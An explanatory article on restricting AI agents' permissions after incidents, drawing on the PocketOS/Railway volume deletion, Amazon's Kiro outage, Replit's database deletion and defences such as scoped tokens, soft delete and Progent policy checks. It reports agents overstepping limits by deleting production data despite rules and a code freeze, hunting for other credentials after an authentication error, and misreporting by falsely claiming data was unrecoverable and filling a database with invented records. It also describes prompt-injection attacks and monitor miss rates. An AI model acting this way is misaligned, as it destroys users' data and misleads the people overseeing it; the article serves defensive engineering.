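# Narrowing AI agents' permissions after incidents while keeping the assistant available

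## Removing an agent's actions while its chat stays on

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, change data or click on web pages. Agents sometimes delete things they should have kept, or follow instructions that a stranger has planted on a website. After such an incident, the agent's maker or user can switch the whole product off, or can narrow its permissions, which means removing or restricting some of its actions while the assistant stays available to talk, read and plan. This gives up less than a shutdown and is easier to defend to users. It may stop the same harm from happening again or make a repeat easy to repair, but it may also leave another way for the same failure to happen.

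### How a chat model comes to act

A language model by itself produces text. To make an agent of it, a developer writes a program around the model with a set of tools, each with a name, a description and a list of the details it needs. The program sends these tool definitions to the model along with the user's message. To use a tool, the model includes a tool call in its reply, which is a structured request that names the tool and fills in the details. The program runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which then either answers the user or makes another call. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic runs the code for a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, but that code is also separate from the model.

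OpenAI's *Function calling*, the corresponding guide for the models behind ChatGPT, describes the same loop and two settings that can limit an agent's actions. One restricts the model to a chosen subset of its tools. The other, "none", has the same effect as supplying no tools, so the conversation continues without any actions.

Many tool calls go to an outside service, such as a database, an email provider or a cloud host. The service decides whether to accept a request by checking a credential (often called a token), a secret that proves the request is allowed. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), a technical standard for granting such access on the web, defines an access token as a string that stands for a specific scope, meaning the set of actions it permits, and a specific lifetime. In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing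 site. If she gave it her password, it could do anything she can do there, and to cut it off she would have to change the password, which would also cut off every other service that uses it. If the printing service has its own token, it can only fetch the photos, and she can revoke that token alone. Likewise, an agent with its own token can do only what that token permits, and the token can be revoked without cutting off anything else.

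This arrangement is based on the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the access its current task needs. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, apply it to an agent's list of tools. An agent asked to summarise an email doesn't need tools for sending, forwarding or deleting email. If it has them anyway when it reads a message from an attacker, safety depends entirely on the model not using them.

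### The path of one request

Suppose a user types "clean up this table" to an agent connected to a company's database. The user means the duplicate rows.

1. The program sends the sentence to the model, together with a tool list that includes a tool for running database commands.
2. The model makes one call to read the table and then proposes another, a command that deletes rows.
3. The program receives the proposed command.
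4. The program passes the command to the database along with the agent's credential.
5. The database checks what the credential permits, then either carries out the command or returns an error, and the program reports the outcome to the model.

The earliest place to stop a deletion is step 1, where the developer can leave the tool off the list. Iyer and Babu distinguish this from a guardrail, which judges an action after the model has attempted it, whereas withholding a tool removes the option beforehand. This works only if the program refuses any call to a tool that isn't on the list. The tools must also be narrow. If a single tool runs any database command, the developer can't stop the agent from deleting or destroying data without also stopping it from reading data.

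At step 3, the program can check the command before running it by applying a fixed rule, waiting for a person's approval, or having another model judge it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the last approach in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A second model reviews the user's messages and the proposed tool calls, then allows or blocks each action. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls and allowed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as approval for an action the user had never mentioned.

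The database makes the last check, at step 5, and applies it however persuasive or wrong the model's output is. PostgreSQL's *Privileges*, from the manual of a widely used database system, lists separate rights to read a table, add rows, change rows, delete rows and empty the table. An operator can therefore let the agent read the table and correct its values but refuse every deletion. Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, a copy of a later edition of the same manual, explains that the right to destroy the table itself comes with owning it and can't be granted or revoked separately. If the agent connects as the table's owner, revoking individual rights will not reliably protect the table. The operator has to connect the agent through another account that has no share in the ownership.

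Even the database checks only the credential that the agent presents. Anthropic's internal incident log describes an agent that hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens. If the agent had found a valid token with wider permissions, the outside service would have allowed any action that token permitted.

### Between doing nothing and switching off

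Narrowing an agent's permissions can mean anything from removing a few of its abilities to leaving it able only to talk. An operator might remove deletion altogether, remove it only on the live system that serves real users, or require approval for it. The maker of a browser agent might block whole categories of websites. A full pause goes further than narrowing, ending the useful conversation along with the harmful action.

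An instruction in the prompt ("do not touch the other tables") does not narrow an agent's permissions, because the agent can still do the forbidden thing, but it does affect the agent's behaviour. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on matched pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the prompt spelled out what the user had authorised. The agent overstepped in 17.1% of runs without that statement and in none with it. However, users rarely write such statements, since doing so means foreseeing what the agent might do wrong. The program around the model also made a large difference. One Claude model overstepped in 1.1% of runs inside OpenHands, a coding agent that asks before continuing, and in as many as 27.7% inside more permissive products. These products differ in other ways too, so the gap does not measure the effect of asking, but it is hard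 to explain by the model alone.

An early case of narrowing came in 2023, when ChatGPT was mostly a chatbot with a few experimental tools. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company began rolling out web browsing to paying subscribers as a beta on 12 May 2023 and disabled it on 3 July. OpenAI had learned that browsing could "occasionally display content in ways we don't want"; for example, a user who asked for the full text of a web page might get it. In a longer statement, quoted by Nicastro (2023) in *OpenAI Disables ChatGPT Bing Web Browser Plugin*, OpenAI said it wanted to do right by content owners. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s Bing browsing feature disabled over paywall access flaw* reported that some users had found they could use the feature to get around paywalls.

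On 3 July, OpenAI removed the browsing option from ChatGPT's menu, but ChatGPT kept answering. On 6 July, the company began giving the same subscribers a code interpreter, a new tool that runs programs and can work on files the user uploads. OpenAI was evidently deciding on each tool separately. Browsing came back on 27 September and left beta on 17 October.

Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Relaunches Browse With Bing Respecting Robots.txt Protocols* (2023), drawing on OpenAI's announcement, reported that the browsing feature returned with two changes. It now followed robots.txt, a file in which a website states what automated visitors may fetch, and it identified itself so that sites could control its access or keep it out. Removing the feature for twelve weeks had closed this path to paywalled text, but it had also stopped subscribers' harmless browsing. Neither change by itself would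 prevent the model from reproducing the full text of a page that a site had left open to it.

### Three causes of failure

The ChatGPT case was mild, and nobody lost data. Agents that can write and delete data do worse damage, and the causes vary. A request to clean up a table, for example, can go wrong in at least three ways.

An agent asked to remove duplicates from one table may also delete a second table because it looks unused. This is overreach, an action on an ordinary task that the user did not ask for or authorise. Some papers call it overeager behaviour. Qu and colleagues count an action as overreach if it falls outside what the prompt explicitly or implicitly authorises and either changes something or reads from a sensitive place, such as a folder of keys. Their main example is a request to tidy a folder of five files: two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one looks old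 but holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four coding agents they tried deleted the passwords. All three would have passed an ordinary test of ability because the rubbish was gone. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up benchmark covering four agents and five models, found overreach in 19.51% of its harmless tasks. Its scenarios are designed to provoke overreach, so the rate in everyday work may well be lower.

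In the second version, one of the rows contains a sentence that someone else wrote, telling the agent to email the table to an outside address, and the agent does it. This is prompt injection, in which an agent reads text placed in a page, email or file and wrongly obeys it as an instruction. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it for interview. Such attacks are possible because a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can repair the classic form of that flaw, but the NCSC argues that language models are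 "inherently confusable" and advises builders to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack because they cannot expect a cure. If that is right, there is a strong case for taking powers away from agents that read strangers' text, however good the model is.

In the third version, the agent is simply wrong about what a command will do. For example, it deletes the rows it meant to delete, but from the live database, which it mistook for a test copy. Anthropic calls these honest mistakes, in which the agent misjudges the "blast radius", or how far an action's effects reach. Its examples are an agent treating a shared resource as a test one and an agent wrongly assuming that a branch of code is its own.

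Anthropic adds a fourth cause, a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own, and wrote when it introduced auto mode that it did not see this in practice. It also points out that blocking the action is the right defence whatever the cause. That is true of the first attempt, and it is a large part of why narrowing is appealing, since an operator can revoke a right to delete before anyone has worked out why the agent used it. What happens after that probably depends on the cause. An agent that has mistaken the live database for a test copy may learn of its mistake from the error message. An overreaching agent may look for another way to finish its task. A person who planted an injection can rewrite it to target whichever tools remain.

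### What counts as containment

A restriction contains a failure if it makes the same harm impossible or keeps it small and reversible. Applying this test to the table gives three possible outcomes.

The harm is prevented if the agent's credential no longer lets it delete rows from the live table and it has no other way to lose the data. The harm is limited and reversible if the agent can still delete rows but the system keeps them for a set period during which the owner can restore them (soft delete). If the agent can't delete rows but can still change them, it can overwrite every row with blanks, and the company still loses its data. Only the first two outcomes are containment. A test that only confirms the block on deletion would miss the third, because the block works as designed.

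Iyer and Babu tested a system that keeps a dangerous tool off the agent's list until the task needs it and a trusted source, such as the user, has authorised it. On their benchmark, this eliminated the dangerous calls that injected text was trying to cause, and the pattern held across seven commercially hosted models. The defence failed when they let injected text forge the authorisation. They say the method also doesn't stop an agent from misusing a tool after proper approval, giving an approved tool the wrong details, or doing harm with tools that count as low-risk. It would therefore not stop an agent that is allowed to delete duplicates from writing a command that matches every row.

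Some restrictions follow real damage. Replit, whose agent builds and runs software for its users, separated development databases from live ones after the agent destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025. Other restrictions come at least partly from a company's own testing. Anthropic drew the examples for auto mode from its log of internal incidents, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes months of further tests before the default changed, including attacks by outside specialists and a controlled study. Whether auto mode narrows the agent's permissions depends on how closely the user supervised it before. It adds checks for people who had let the agent run without any, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step back for people who had carefully read and approved each action. Evidence from real failures is also slow to collect. The set of 52 overreaching actions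 was small because each one required Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to catch and label it.

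## Tracing the incident to a permission and choosing what to remove

After an incident, the operator first has to find out which permission the agent used by tracing the path from the user's instruction through the tool, credential and service to the damage. Even a sensible-looking restriction will not prevent a repeat if it does not affect any step in this path.

### Logs and the agent's own explanation

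An agent's explanation of an incident is usually fluent, but it may be wrong about why the agent acted, because the model writes it afterwards from the text in front of it. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) take this as a working assumption in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They want the harness, the program around the model that carries out its tool calls, to write the records and keep them where the agent can't alter them. For each action, the harness would record the tool, the details of the call, the time, the approval or permission behind it, and the earlier text that the details came from.

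Many existing logs hold much less. Shah and Kathrotia cite a replay of stored agent logs in which approvals rarely appeared and timestamps never did. They also tested their own scheme on 240 simulated runs, half of them with a planted fault. The step at fault could be identified from a log of tool calls alone in 16.7% of the faulty runs, and from their full records in 98.3%. Without the fields for authorisation and saved server state, the figure fell to 65.0%. Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults and designed the records to catch them, so an ordinary operator should expect a smaller gain. Still, an operator needs to know which credential authorised a call to know which one to revoke.

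### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its live database on Railway, a cloud host. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion of PocketOS's database to Friday, 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account that weekend, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

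According to Crane, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing changes before they go live. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the disk on which a database stores its data. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task, then sent a single command, volumeDelete, to Railway's API. The command deleted the volume, which held the production data, in nine seconds.

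When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken its rules against destructive actions. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, although the part about staging is plausible and someone with access to Railway's records could check it. Relying on the reply could also lead to the wrong fix, which is to write firmer rules. PocketOS already had explicit safety rules in its project settings, on top of Cursor's built-in instructions. Investigators can instead trace the command, which Crane also published, to the token and the API that accepted it.

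Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains, and writes that nothing in Railway's setup warned that it could also delete volumes. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that the token was account-scoped, the widest kind Railway offers. Narrower kinds existed, he wrote, but the setup process didn't make clear which to pick, and the easiest route produced a token with more access than the job required. Railway (2026) had described much the same problem three months earlier, in January, when it announced a new login system for outside applications. Until then, it wrote, users had to create a token with the right scope themselves and "hope they didn't mess up the permissions".

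Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, so that every token is in effect a master key. Railway's documentation page *Public API* lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace (a team's shared area), and for one environment within one project. Crane is wrong about environments but seems to be right about operations, because these token types limit only where a token works and don't separate changing a domain from deleting a volume. A token for staging alone would have prevented the deletion, but if PocketOS needed the token to manage domains on its live services, even the narrowest suitable one would probably have let the agent delete the live volume.

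The API made the mistake much worse because it deleted volumes immediately. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, its website for human users, had 48 hours to change their mind. Railway's documentation page *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warned that the command "will permanently delete the volume and all its data".

Another customer had already lost data this way. *Postgress volume lost*, posted by antjanlaban on Railway's support forum on 13 April 2026, describes a database that wouldn't start because it had two volumes attached. The customer had tried to fix this by deleting one with volumeDelete, but had picked the one with the production data. A Railway employee quoted the documentation's warning and replied that the deletion was permanent because the API bypassed the dashboard's safeguard. The post mentions no AI agent. Both customers lost data when an attempted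 repair deleted the wrong volume, and an undo period in the API would have helped them both. Anyone tracing an agent's mistake should therefore look for reports from people who have made the same one, since these may already identify the permission.

The backups also seemed to be gone. Crane found that Railway stored each volume's backups with the volume, and PocketOS's most recent usable copy was three months old. That Saturday, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data.

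On 27 April Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had sent word that the data had been recovered. Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), also reported that the data was back, apparently in full. Abdelwahab explained that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, and that the API's deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. The lasting loss was small, but PocketOS couldn't have restored the data itself, and Railway had told antjanlaban that the same kind of deletion was permanent.

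### Whether Railway's changes prevent a repeat

Within days, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that volume deletions through the API would wait 48 hours before becoming permanent, as they already did in the dashboard. Abdelwahab added that Railway had delayed the deletion of the backups and would review how it presents token scopes to users.

The first two changes made the agent's action reversible without narrowing the agent's permissions. An agent holding the same token can still send the same command, and Railway will still accept it. The review of token scopes might lead people to give future agents less access, but only if they create tokens with narrower scopes.

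Abdelwahab wrote that after the API change, "this issue can't happen moving forward". This appears to be true for the exact sequence at PocketOS, because Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, well inside the new undo period. The undo period also works in practice, judging by a complaint from meirelon in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*. The customer deleted a leftover volume through the API several times, saw it still listed each time, and concluded that deletion was broken. Railway replied that the volume was in its 48-hour waiting period.

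The same exchange shows that the waiting period helps only if someone notices the loss or reads Railway's email in time. The success message said the volume was deleted but didn't mention the waiting period, and the link for restoring the volume went out by email. The dashboard doesn't show volumes that no longer belong to a running service, so meirelon could neither see the pending deletion there nor cancel it. If an agent deletes a little-used volume on a Friday afternoon, the period ends on Sunday afternoon, before most offices reopen.

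Soft delete also has a smaller drawback. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer who had deleted a service couldn't install a fresh copy because the old volume still counted towards a storage limit. The customer asked for a way to force the deletion. If Railway offered one through the API, an agent could use it too.

An agent can still destroy a customer's data on Railway. An account token can perform any API action that its owner can, and according to a Railway guide to locking down live projects, any secret that the customer has not sealed can be read through the API. An agent with a wide token could presumably read an unsealed database password, log in to the database and delete every row. The undo period for volumes would not apply, because the volume itself would not have been deleted. In May 2026, siriuswitje reported in *AI agent replaced my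 data volume with empty one* that Railway's own agent had attached a new, empty volume in place of one holding 433 MiB of data. This is one customer's unconfirmed account, but if it's right, the database lost its data without anyone calling the delete command.

Railway's fix also applies only to Railway. In July 2026, Antipov reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (“The database is destroyed. It is my fault”) that an agent running Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it. The database was hosted on Supabase, not Railway, and backups saved only part of the data.

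### What a token is for and what it can do

The wide token remains the main gap. Railway's guide now advises customers to give each token the smallest scope that works and to keep account tokens for "personal scripts on your own machine only". This advice helps protect against a leak from a shared server, but it helps less with a coding agent, which often runs on the developer's own machine. Railway says PocketOS's agent found its token on a developer's machine. Railway's one-command setup for coding agents, described on its Railway for AI Coding Agents page, also leaves the agent "signed in as you".

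Other services let customers limit a token by action. DigitalOcean's *genai_genie:delete* describes a permission to delete one type of resource, separate from the permission to view it. Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) introduced presets, including one for a read-only token. Railway's customers have asked for something similar. In *API Token Read Only Access*, a forum member told one of them, mariocodesforfun, that a token should inherit the access of the user who made it. If that is right, an operator could work around the problem by creating a separate member account for the agent, giving it a limited project role, and issuing the agent's token from that account. Railway's Editor role can deploy software but can't take destructive actions such as deleting a service, and its Viewer role can only read.

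The operator should then test what the token can do, because a service may accept more than its designers intended. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Railway itself in October 2026, in which an attacker stole a credential that Railway had intended only for finishing software builds. An internal scheduling system also accepted the credential, which let the attacker read records of other customers' builds, some of which contained secrets. Railway revoked the credential the same day and believed it had closed the route. It didn't yet know that the attacker had already used the credential to copy Railway's own source code, which made later stages of the attack faster. By the end, the attacker had obtained secrets from up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. After revoking a credential, the operator still has to find out what it was used to access.

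### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

The PocketOS incident is unusually easy to trace because Crane published the command and Railway confirmed it. The December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services is harder to trace because Amazon and the press disagree about what kind of failure it was.

The Financial Times first reported the incident in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A customer-facing system was then interrupted for 13 hours. The newspaper reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them and gave them the same permissions, and that the engineers hadn't needed the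 second person's approval that AWS would normally require. It also described another outage, involving a different Amazon coding tool.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. It attributed the fault to a misconfigured role (the set of permissions attached to a user) and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting. It called the claim of a second event affecting AWS entirely false. TechTarget noted in *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted a production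 environment.

In both accounts, an agent was working with an engineer's overly broad permissions, which is the fact that matters most for the repair. Amazon is right that a person could have done the same damage with those permissions, as antjanlaban did at Railway. But that doesn't mean the agent played no part. Permission to delete something doesn't explain why it was deleted, and if the Financial Times is right, the agent chose a drastic solution that its engineers had not asked for. Outsiders can't settle this because Amazon has not published the logs.

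Amazon then added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. This requires a second person's involvement but doesn't remove the ability to delete. The statement leaves unclear whether a colleague must approve each change or only the engineer's access. Reviewing each change could catch a plan to delete and recreate an environment, but if only access is reviewed, an agent could still carry out that plan once the access is in place.

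A later dispute at Amazon involved a failure that no restriction on an agent's tools would have stopped. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on a run of outages at Amazon's shopping site in March. An internal document prepared for a meeting at first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but someone removed the phrase before the meeting. Amazon responded that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that an engineer in that incident had followed bad advice an agent drew from an outdated internal wiki. In its correction of the coverage, Amazon said its systems had let the error have a broader impact than it should have. On that account, the agent only gave advice and the engineer made the change, so the engineer's permissions were the ones to narrow.

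### What to remove

Once the operator knows the path, they can consider removing the action, the target, the credential, or the agent's freedom to act without approval. At PocketOS, removing each would have had a different effect.

The token had to be revoked first because that is quick. Revoking it would also have stopped any script that used it to manage domains, so PocketOS would have needed a replacement with less access. The agent had never been given this token for its task, so an operator who reviewed only its assigned tools and accounts would have missed it. The review therefore has to cover every secret the agent could read, including those in old files.

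If the action were removed, no credential the agent can reach would let it delete a volume. This would cause little inconvenience, because a company rarely needs to delete a production volume and a person can do it when needed. The agent could still damage data in other ways, such as overwriting it.

Removing the target would keep the agent out of production but still let it delete anything in staging. This suits an agent that confuses the two, as PocketOS's agent apparently did, and Replit made a similar choice when it separated development databases from live ones. However, the agent then can't make repairs when the live system has a fault, which is often when people most want its help.

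The remaining option is to require approval, as Amazon did. This makes most sense for actions that the agent needs to take on the live system and where a mistake would do serious damage. How well it works depends on whether the approver understands the request, and the evidence on that is mixed. If the agent almost never needs an action, removing the permission is safer, because nobody can then approve the action by mistake.

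### Where to enforce the rule

An operator can state a restriction in the prompt, build it into the agent's software, or have the outside service apply it.

The prompt is the easiest place to put a restriction, but also the weakest. PocketOS had its rules there, and the agent deleted the volume anyway. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, between 84% and 96% of the security rules in agents' instruction files had no matching control in the software. Written rules can also be lost during a long session. When the model's memory fills up, many agents replace older text with a summary, and in another study these summaries kept on average only 17% of the limits that users had set.

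The service is the strongest place to enforce a limit, because its check applies whichever route the agent takes. In April 2026, Railway already had safer routes for agents, including a connection with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab wrote of this connection that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". But by his own account, PocketOS's agent had skipped Railway's safeguards by going straight to the older API. A safe set of tools doesn't confine an agent that can also run any command and has found a token with broad permissions. Crane drew the same conclusion and argued that enforcement belongs in the API and the token system. But most operators don't control the services they use. PocketOS could not have added an undo period to Railway's API, and would have had to wait for Railway to offer tokens limited by action.

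The operator often controls the agent's software, which can apply rules that an outside service doesn't offer. Developers seem to make little use of this by default. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of three frameworks for building agents, which found that all three controlled which tools an agent could see, but none checked the details of each call unless the developer added a check.

### A fixed check on every tool call

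Such a check can be deterministic, meaning that the same call under the same rules always gets the same answer, without using a model to decide. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of this kind, which sits between the agent and its tools and holds a list of rules called a policy. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on the details of the call. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice.

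When the agent calls a tool, Progent checks that tool's "forbid" rules first and blocks the call if one matches. Otherwise, it checks the "allow" rules and lets the call through if one matches. It blocks any call that no rule covers.

Writing a policy by hand for every task would be impractical, so Progent has a language model draft one from the user's request and revise it as the agent learns more. That model may also read the attacker's text, which could influence its revisions. Shi and colleagues therefore have Progent apply a revision automatically only if it is a narrowing, meaning that the old policy already allowed every call the new one allows. Any other revision is an expansion, and Progent holds it for approval. A solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, determines which kind each revision is. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore shrink but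 not grow, a property the paper calls monotonic confinement.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to Slack, so the agent needs three more tools, and this expansion requires approval. After the agent finds that the user's Slack name is "alice", Progent narrows the Slack rule to that recipient without requiring approval. One of the emails then contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call. If the attacker's text also leads the model that revises the policy to propose a rule allowing the agent to send email, the solver will flag the proposal as an expansion and the user can refuse it.

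Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks with planted instructions. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate (the share of attacks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted) fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these runs, they approved every policy expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion on AgentDojo, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly little to do.

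A simpler defence than Progent had a model pick the tools each task needed and removed the rest, without checking the details of individual calls. It let more attacks through, and the agent completed less of its ordinary work. An operator who can only keep or remove a whole tool must either allow its harmful uses or lose its harmless ones. Restricting the tool by recipient, folder or environment often avoids that choice.

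These results concern prompt injection. Shi and colleagues assume that the user's request is harmless and that an attacker controls some of what the agent reads. In the PocketOS incident, the agent overreached without any attack. The benchmarks don't measure whether a policy that a model drafted for a staging task would have withheld permission to delete a volume. If the policy had allowed the deletion, a fixed check would have allowed it too. Progent also can't stop harm that an agent does using only the permissions its task needs, or harm done through the text of an answer.

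PocketOS's agent sent its deletion request with a general-purpose command that can contact any web address, so a rule forbidding a tool called "delete volume" would never have matched. The operator would have needed a rule that listed the commands or addresses the agent may use and blocked everything else. Progent can run as a proxy between the agent and its outside tools, which spares the user from changing the agent's code, but in that mode it doesn't cover tools built into the agent. If the command line is built in, the developer has to put the check inside the agent.

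The reply to a blocked call also matters. By default, Progent tells the agent why the call was refused and adds: "Please try other tools or arguments and continue to finish the user task." This helps after a prompt injection, because the agent abandons the attacker's task and returns to the user's. But when an agent is inclined to work around obstacles, as at PocketOS, the same message encourages it to look for another way to do what was blocked. Progent can instead end the run or let the user decide, and either is probably better for a blocked deletion.

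## Separating development from live systems at Replit

After its own incident, Replit moved live data out of its agent's reach but let the agent keep its tools. The agent can still delete rows, columns and whole tables, but now in a database meant for building and testing. If the live app has its own database, this prevents the kind of deletion that prompted the change. The agent can still reach live data in other ways, most of which become available when the user publishes the app.

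### The deletion in July 2025

Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, founded SaaStr, a community for people in the online software business. In July 2025 he was making an app for it on Replit by "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in conversation and an agent writes it. After nine days and more than 100 hours of work, the agent deleted the app's database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. The Stack, a technology news site, reproduced Lemkin's 18 July post announcing the loss.

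Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change the program. The freeze, which Fortune described as a protective measure, consisted only of instructions to the agent, and Replit had no means of enforcing a freeze. SaaStr writes that the agent kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters.

The agent could do so much damage because Replit used one database for both building the app and serving its live users. SaaStr admits it hadn't realised this. A destructive command that the agent ran while building therefore also affected the live records.

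The agent later claimed that it had "panicked" when its queries returned nothing. That explanation is as weak as the one PocketOS's agent gave, and Lemkin didn't post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. The Stack also doubted whether "production" was the right word for a project he had built so quickly. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the fact most relevant to the repair. In a post that Fortune quoted, he wrote that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this "should never be possible".

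The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data. Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says*, which summarises a report in The Register, quotes the agent's claim to have "destroyed all database versions" and mentions a database that the agent had filled with 4,000 records of invented people. Replit had a rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, and Lemkin got the data back. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide already explained that a rollback also reverses database changes.

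SaaStr writes that the false answer nearly prevented the recovery, and attributes the answer partly to the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation. Replit later gave the agent that access, which was a sensible fix. Narrowing the agent's permissions would not have solved this problem, because the agent could have given the same wrong answer without any power to delete.

### From Masad's promise to the first release

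Masad responded on Sunday 20 July, two days after Lemkin's post. He wrote that Replit had worked over the weekend and begun rolling out automatic separation of development and production databases "to prevent this categorically". Replit announced the first release the next day. Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), a digest of posts from Replit's blog, describes the release as a beta for new apps. Replit said it would later migrate existing apps automatically.

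A second post, on 29 July, mentioned Lemkin's case and listed the other changes, including better rollback and a planned chat-only mode. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reported that Lemkin was still using Replit after what he called "mega improvements".

Replit had probably started separating its databases before the incident, because three days is very little time to design and build separate ones. A reply in the Replit forum thread *Remix an app uses the same database on new app* mentions a "bigger rework for databases" that would separate development from production. Plushcap's *Safe Vibe Coding* summarises a Replit post that lists the separation among new features and is not among Replit's posts for July 2025. If the reply and the post both came before the incident, Replit already knew about the weakness and the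 deletion sped up the repair.

The order of the rollout also limits how far Masad's word "categorically" applies. An app created on 21 July had little live data to lose. Apps already serving customers from a shared database had the most to lose, but they had to wait for the migration, and some were still waiting in the spring of 2026.

### Two databases behind one name

An app on Replit finds its database through an environment variable, a named setting that the system supplies to a program when it runs. Replit's documentation page *Development and production databases* explains that this variable, DATABASE_URL, holds the address of the development database in the editor, on the command line and in the agent's sessions, and the address of the production database in the published app.

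The agent can therefore write code that saves a new customer and test it on the development database. Once published, the same code will save real customers in the production database. Even if the agent believes it is working on live data, it reaches only the development copy as long as it uses the standard connection.

For most apps, the agent can also look at live data through a read replica, a read-only copy of the production database that Replit keeps up to date, though very recent changes can take a moment to appear. If a customer complains that an order has vanished, the agent can check whether the order is in the live data and look for the fault in the code. Only the user can put the order back, either by switching on editing in Replit's database tool, which opens production data in read-only mode, or by correcting the code and publishing again.

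Unlike Lemkin's instructions in capital letters, this restriction doesn't depend on what the agent decides to do. The replica stops the agent from changing the data, but the agent can still read customers' details, which may include text that strangers have typed into the app's forms. An attacker could put a prompt injection in that text, and the agent would still be able to change the code and the development database.

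The separation also depends on the user having published the app, because Replit creates the production database at publication. Until then, the app has only a development database. Someone who spent nine days today filling an unpublished app with real records would be keeping them all where the agent is allowed to delete them, with the rollback feature as protection. Replit's *Data recovery* explains that a rollback returns the files, the development database and the agent's memory to an earlier checkpoint, but never changes production. Live data has a separate recovery system, so the tool that restored Lemkin's records would not restore a production database now.

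### Publishing a dropped column

The development and production databases can't differ in structure for long. If the agent adds a feature that stores birthdays, the published code will fail unless the production database also has a place to store them. Replit therefore copies structural changes, such as new or deleted columns and tables, from development to production when the user publishes. The agent can't directly alter the production database, but it can prepare a change that the user applies by publishing.

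Plushcap's *Building Production-Ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* summarises how Replit's engineers built this step. They adapted drizzle-kit, an existing programming tool, to compare the structures of the two databases at publication and write a migration, the set of commands that would give the production database the same structure as the development one. No language model writes these commands, so the same two structures should always produce the same migration.

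Suppose a shop's app has a customer table with a phone number column. The development database has ten invented customers, and the production database has 5,000 real ones. The user asks the agent to shorten the sign-up form.

1. The agent removes the phone field from the form and drops the phone column from the development database. Ten invented numbers disappear. The live app carries on as before.
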